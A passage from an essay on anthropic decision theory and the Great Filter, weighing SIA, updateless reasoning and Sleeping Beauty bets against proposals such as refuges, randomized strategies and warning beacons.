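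Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* goes further and defends updating against the objection that it leads to certain loss. In the standard example, Beauty is put to sleep on Sunday after a fair coin toss. She wakes once on heads and twice on tails, and can't tell her wakings apart. With round numbers, her Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking she can take a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

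The Sunday bet is favourable. Under the self-indication assumption, Beauty should assign tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. As an evidential decision theorist, she also reasons that if she accepts the bet now, she will accept it at both wakings, so she expects to win $12 on tails. The second bet therefore looks favourable too, with an expected gain of about $1.67. But if she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

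DiGiovanni agrees that Beauty should commit on Sunday to refusing the later bet, if she can. If she can't, he doesn't think it is irrational to accept it, because the certain loss comes from combining two decisions she made with different information. A critic replied that she counts tails twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings, like someone who reads two recipes for purple paint and adds the red both times. DiGiovanni rejects the comparison because counting tails in the probability is part of judging what the world is like, while counting it in the winnings is part of deciding what to do. He finds it bizarrely ad hoc to adjust beliefs about the world to suit a theory of choice.

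Beauty had a Sunday self who could regret the loss, but nobody "floated around in a void" before knowing whether they would exist, as DiGiovanni puts it elsewhere. Without such an earlier self, it is harder to say who makes a mistake by taking their survival as given and calling a late filter bad news.

In the comments on DiGiovanni's defence, Wei Dai asked him to imagine resolving today to become updateless once he has settled the philosophy, using today's beliefs as the starting point. DiGiovanni might then reflect that at 15 he would have made the same resolution if he had known about updatelessness, and ask why he shouldn't act as if he had. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from the point of view of an imagined predecessor, and that he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds "when the real world has its own problems to fix". Wei Dai said his position was essentially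 the same as when he wrote about selfish values. He can object that values like Hanson's are inconsistent, but he has not concluded that people should give them up.

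## What a late filter implies for action

Wei Dai and Hanson disagree about whether a late filter is bad news, but both think it can justify spending more on protection. Hanson started from SIA, which convinced him that a late filter is likely. In the last paragraph of *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Wei Dai reaches the same advice without deciding which kind of universe we live in. Under UDT, we choose for all our copies, some of whom face late filters while others have only early filters behind them. If all of them put more resources into protection, the copies facing late filters gain, and the others lose resources they could have used for something else. But copies of us are more common where the filter is late, so a utilitarian can approve of the spending.

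The commenter alyssavance thought this contradicted the post's title, since anything we want to prevent must be bad news. Wei Dai replied that the title only compared a late filter with an early one.

### Counting the copies

The post contains no figures, but a small example shows how its argument works. Suppose two universes are equally likely. One has a late filter and 1,000 civilizations like ours, and the other has an early filter and one such civilization. Each civilization gives up c to protect itself. Protection is worth nothing to a civilization that doesn't face a late filter and b to one that does, where b already allows for the chance that protection fails.

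| What the decision-maker adds up | Spend if | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All civilizations, at even odds | 1,000(b − c) − c > 0 | b > 1.001c |
| Their own civilization, at SIA's odds | (1,000/1,001)b − c > 0 | b > 1.001c |
| The average civilization in each universe, at even odds | (b − c) − c > 0 | b > 2c |

The first row is Wei Dai's argument and the second is Hanson's. These two rows always give the same answer, because it makes no difference whether the factor of 1,000 enters as a number of beneficiaries or as a probability. (Someone who used both would count it twice and get a threshold of 1.000001c.) The third row is for someone who cares about how well the average civilization does. If protection is worth one and a half times its cost, someone using either of the first two rows will pay for it, but someone using the third won't.

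### Values in place of probabilities

Armstrong (2017) developed this pattern into a general method in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. His agents use the odds an outsider would give, without adjusting them for their own existence. They recognize that agents in the same position will decide alike, and choose whatever turns out best by their own values.

He illustrates this with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, a price of £x gives her an expected profit of ½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x, so she should pay up to 67p, as someone who believed in SIA would. If she averages over her wakings, the expected profit is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she should pay up to 50p, as someone who believed in SSA would. She can make either calculation without settling the probability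 of tails.

An average utilitarian can even appear to fear doom. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, with ten people in total if it does and five if it doesn't. The agent can choose a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The first is worth an expected 5p per person and the second 7.5p, because only the second can pay out when there are just five people to share the money. The agent therefore prefers the second coupon, though it considers survival exactly as likely as heads.

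The result also depends on who is included in the average. If the average utilitarian in our example also counts a million other civilizations in each universe that are unaffected by the decision, the threshold falls from 2c back to about 1.001c. Similarly, Armstrong finds that selfish agents follow SIA's odds if they identify with one particular body, and SSA's odds if they identify with whichever psychologically identical person exists. So Hanson would need to say exactly whom he cares about, not just that his values are less than universal.

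### Copies against resources

Wei Dai's argument counts copies as if they all had the same amount at stake. A commenter on the post objected that copies with only an early filter may each end up controlling far more than the rest. A lone civilization with no filter ahead of it may fill its galaxy, so any delay could lose it a great deal. If it loses 1,000 times as much from protecting itself as each of the others does, the condition becomes 1,000(b − c) − 1,000c > 0, and the threshold is 2c again.

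That calculation leaves out what a civilization gains by getting past a late filter, which is also a whole galaxy or more. Suppose each of the 1,000 civilizations has one chance in 1,000 of colonizing its universe, so that on average one succeeds. Protection raises each civilization's chance by a fraction x, but uses up a fraction y of whatever future it has. The late-filter universe then gains about x − y of a colonized universe, and the early-filter universe loses y. Protection is worthwhile if x is more than 2y. The condition is the same for a million civilizations with one chance in a million each, because the number of civilizations cancels out.

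Lukas Finnveden came to a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model of how civilizations spread between galaxies. In his model, the number of copies of us depends on how easily life and intelligence arise, not on what happens to civilizations afterwards. Counting copies therefore gives great weight to worlds with severe late filters, as in Grace's argument. But a severe late filter also reduces what each copy can achieve, by roughly the same factor. Someone who adds up all value and expects most of it to lie in the far future should therefore decide using the original odds, because the two effects nearly cancel.

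Finnveden notes an exception for people who care only about those alive now. A shelter that saves its occupants helps them just as much whether or not their descendants reach other stars, so the benefit doesn't shrink as the number of copies grows. For people with this view, the threshold stays close to 1.001c.

His model also suggests that some of the benefit of our survival comes at the expense of other civilizations. Setting aside the most severe late filters, he estimates that our descendants would reach about 5% of the accessible universe before anyone else, and that other civilizations would eventually have settled 64% of that region without us. If those civilizations are as valuable as ours, preventing our extinction is worth only 36% as much as if their loss didn't matter.

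In 2014 a commenter on another LessWrong post made the stronger claim that the anthropic argument for a late filter disappears under UDT. The commenter said late-filter universes have more decision-makers, but each has a poor chance of success, so we should use the prior odds. Another reader couldn't see why, since colonizing the universe would be worth the same to us whether we were the first to reach our stage or thousands had failed before us.

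The reader is right about the prize, but each civilization's smaller chance of winning it offsets the larger number of civilizations. This result doesn't depend on UDT. Someone who uses SIA and considers only their own civilization also finds that x must exceed 2y, while still believing that a late filter is 1,000 times more likely. The extra copies don't affect this one kind of decision, but the argument about what to believe is unchanged.

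### If only one kind of universe is possible

Roko, another commenter on Wei Dai's post, questioned whether we have copies in both early-filter and late-filter universes. Perhaps it is a logical fact about how technology develops that an intelligent species can almost never avoid some technological accident, and perhaps the ease with which life begins is a logical fact too. If so, early-filter universes could not exist, and our spending could not hurt anyone in them.

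We can answer that we don't know the logical facts. A distant digit of pi has only one possible value, but someone who hasn't calculated it can still bet on it sensibly. The even odds in our example would then describe our ignorance, and the calculations would stay the same. UDT allows this because it requires only a probability for each possible history, and an agent with limited computing power may give some probability to a history that a perfect mathematician would rule out.

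A well-known example of Bostrom's has the same structure. Physicists are undecided between two theories, one implying a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" who believes in SIA tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Only one theory can be true, as in Roko's case.

Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. If they are total utilitarians, they should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many of them would win if they are right. If they care only about their own winnings, Armstrong says they should bet at even odds. Neither bet requires them to tell the physicists which theory is true.

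Roko's objection does change what the spending is for. Wei Dai asks how we want "the multiverse as a whole to turn out", which suggests that somebody somewhere will benefit. If the filter's place is a logical fact and the filter is early, no one benefits from the spending. But the same is true of any insurance policy that turns out to be unnecessary. Also, nobody can yet rule out either kind of filter, whereas the creator of Fallenstein's AI could see that the digit of pi was odd.

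A more general problem is how an agent should reason about what would happen if a fixed algorithm gave a different output. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions logical counterfactuals in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) and consider them a promising subject for research.

### Would protection work?

So far, b could be any size. Later in 2010 Hanson reviewed the dangers that might make up a late filter and argued that refuges would help against most of them. The dangers he listed were slowly spreading nanotechnology, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and hostile aliens. He left out a rogue AI that expands into space, because we would see the results. Most of the dangers on his list aren't intelligent, so they wouldn't hunt down survivors. But aliens might dig us out, and a refuge would be little help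 against a world government, so he also wanted people to stop broadcasting into space and to try especially hard to avoid totalitarianism. He still thought almost all of the filter was probably behind us, but he wasn't willing to bet our future on it.

The commenter who raised the point about resources also doubted that refuges would work, because if they did, some earlier civilization would have built them and colonized the universe. Any plan of ours needs some chance of working against a filter that almost nobody escapes, so it is unclear why learning that protection usually fails should make us want to spend more on it.

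Suppose 100 civilizations built refuges long before we reached our present stage. If refuges gave each of them a 5% chance of expanding visibly into space, the chance that none did so would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If refuges gave each a 1% chance, it would be about 37%. So the absence of visible civilizations is strong evidence against a 5% success rate, but not against a 1% rate. If more civilizations had built refuges, it would be strong evidence against even lower rates.

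A late filter therefore means that more civilizations need protection, but also that we should expect protection to help each one less. This especially affects Wei Dai's argument because he assumes that our copies make the same choice we do. If 1,000 earlier civilizations had reasoned as we do and built refuges, even a 0.3% success rate would have given about a 95% chance of at least one visible survivor.

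Carl Shulman (2012), in *Future Filter Fatalism*, compares our position to an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting there, as Death had always planned. If almost every civilization like ours fails, almost none adopts a strategy that works, so our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it will fail. To expect success, we would need good reason to think both that our plan was excellent and that hardly anyone else had tried anything as good. Shulman says that knowing about the Great Filter isn't enough to set us apart, but a strategy made possible only by a bizarre fluke might be. He accepts that a plan could improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail.

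One response is to look for unusual plans. In *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy quote Miller and Felton's argument that earlier civilizations most likely tried the strategies that needed few resources and had few side effects. Miller and Felton suggest concentrating on knowledge that was unavailable in the past. For example, if the universe had to expand for another billion years before anyone could detect dark energy, we might learn something from it that older civilizations couldn't.

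Turchin and Yampolskiy propose that humanity choose its path at random. We might use a quantum random number generator to decide whether to give up nanotechnology or high-energy physics experiments, or to develop more slowly. If the filter stops every civilization that follows the most reasonable plan, a random choice might lead us to a different one. They estimate a survival chance of at most about 1/N, where N is the number of civilizations that have already failed. For 100 failures, they suggest about seven random yes-or-no choices, which give 128 possible paths.

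If the success rate were much higher, some earlier civilizations would have used the plan and survived, which would contradict the silence that motivates it. If every civilization chose at random, poor choices might be what kills them. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore add an earlier coin toss to decide whether to randomize, so that about half of all civilizations would still follow their best plan. They call the scheme a last resort, and it would require more global coordination than we have.

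Randomizing could do a lot of harm if the filter is early. Suppose it raises our chance of survival from zero to 1% if the filter is late, but lowers it from 90% to 45% if the filter is early. If we consider only our own civilization, we should randomize only if we are at least 98% sure that the filter is late, so randomizing at even odds would be reckless. But if a late filter means 100 civilizations like ours and an early filter means one, SIA turns even odds into 99%, which is just enough. A total utilitarian who adds up value across civilizations would also randomize at even odds. That holds even if extra survivors in the same universe add nothing, because 100 civilizations with a 1% chance each have about a 63% chance of producing at least one survivor, which outweighs the 45 percentage points lost if the filter is early.

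In 2014, James Miller proposed building automatic radio transmitters that would start broadcasting if civilization collapsed. He compared us to a gladiator who needs one more victory to have his name carved on the coliseum wall. No gladiator has ever managed it, so he considers bribing the owner to carve his name before the fight. Miller accepted that the bribe wouldn't weaken the opponent, but argued that the gladiator would no longer need to fear that he couldn't be the only one ever to get his name on the wall. As a way to survive, this is another case of managing the news. But Miller also suggested that the transmitters could broadcast our last news reports as a warning to other civilizations, which might help them. If the filter is late, we apparently haven't received any such warning.

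### Does SIA point to a late filter at all?

Hanson and Wei Dai both rely on the idea that a late filter means more civilizations at our stage. Armstrong at first accepted Grace's version of this argument, but later in 2010 he decided it was incomplete because it ignored time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is. An empty sky would be no evidence of a filter if we had appeared 2,000 years after the galaxy formed, because we would probably be the first, but it would be overwhelming evidence if we had appeared after a trillion years. So he argued that SIA should count only civilizations that reach our level at about the same time as us and see no aliens.

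Under SIA, we should then expect many such civilizations now, but SIA doesn't directly imply how many there were in the past. Armstrong imagines a galaxy where life takes billions of years to get going and then meets no filter, so the galaxy is now full of civilizations at our level. This scenario is very unlikely, but SIA makes it more likely, and under UDT all the copies in it would count too.

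Armstrong also showed that the result depends on the starting probabilities. He took two early-filter worlds and two late-filter worlds, all equally likely. In each pair, one world had twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. SIA doubled the weight of the larger world in each pair, so the probability of a late filter stayed at one half.

Grace replied that he had cancelled the effect by giving some early-filter worlds more planets. Among worlds of the same size, SIA still favours a late filter. She added that the same trick can cancel ordinary evidence. If one urn holds only odd-numbered balls and another holds both odd and even ones, drawing number 17 is evidence for the first urn, unless we assume someone drew twice as many balls from the second.

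Another commenter argued that if there are many civilizations now, there were probably many a million years ago too, unless their number rose sharply just before our era. A civilization spreading at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, and Earth-like planets have been forming for billions. Unless civilizations almost everywhere arose within a few million years of one another, some of them had time to reach us and didn't. Armstrong expected a full analysis to show that SIA slightly increases the chance of doom.

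The other challenge takes SIA further. Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Shulman, argued that SIA favours worlds where advanced civilizations run huge numbers of simulations of people like us. If an expanding civilization would create a trillion times as many observers in our situation as a galaxy full of doomed civilizations contains, SIA favours the first scenario by a trillion to one, other things being equal. But only a civilization that gets past the filter can run those simulations. On this view, SIA implies that we are probably simulated, and provides little evidence about whether civilizations outside the simulation face a late filter. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA as a guide to decisions, and prefer an approach closer to Armstrong's.

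A commenter replied that both possibilities still look bad for us. If we are simulated, our world will probably end before we reach the stars, because simulating a civilization that spans galaxies would take far more resources than simulating one on a single planet. If we are not simulated, we no longer count the simulated observers, and SIA favours a late filter as before. Another commenter added that our choices probably have much larger effects if we are not simulated, so people who care mainly about the wider universe should give that possibility more weight in their plans than in their beliefs.
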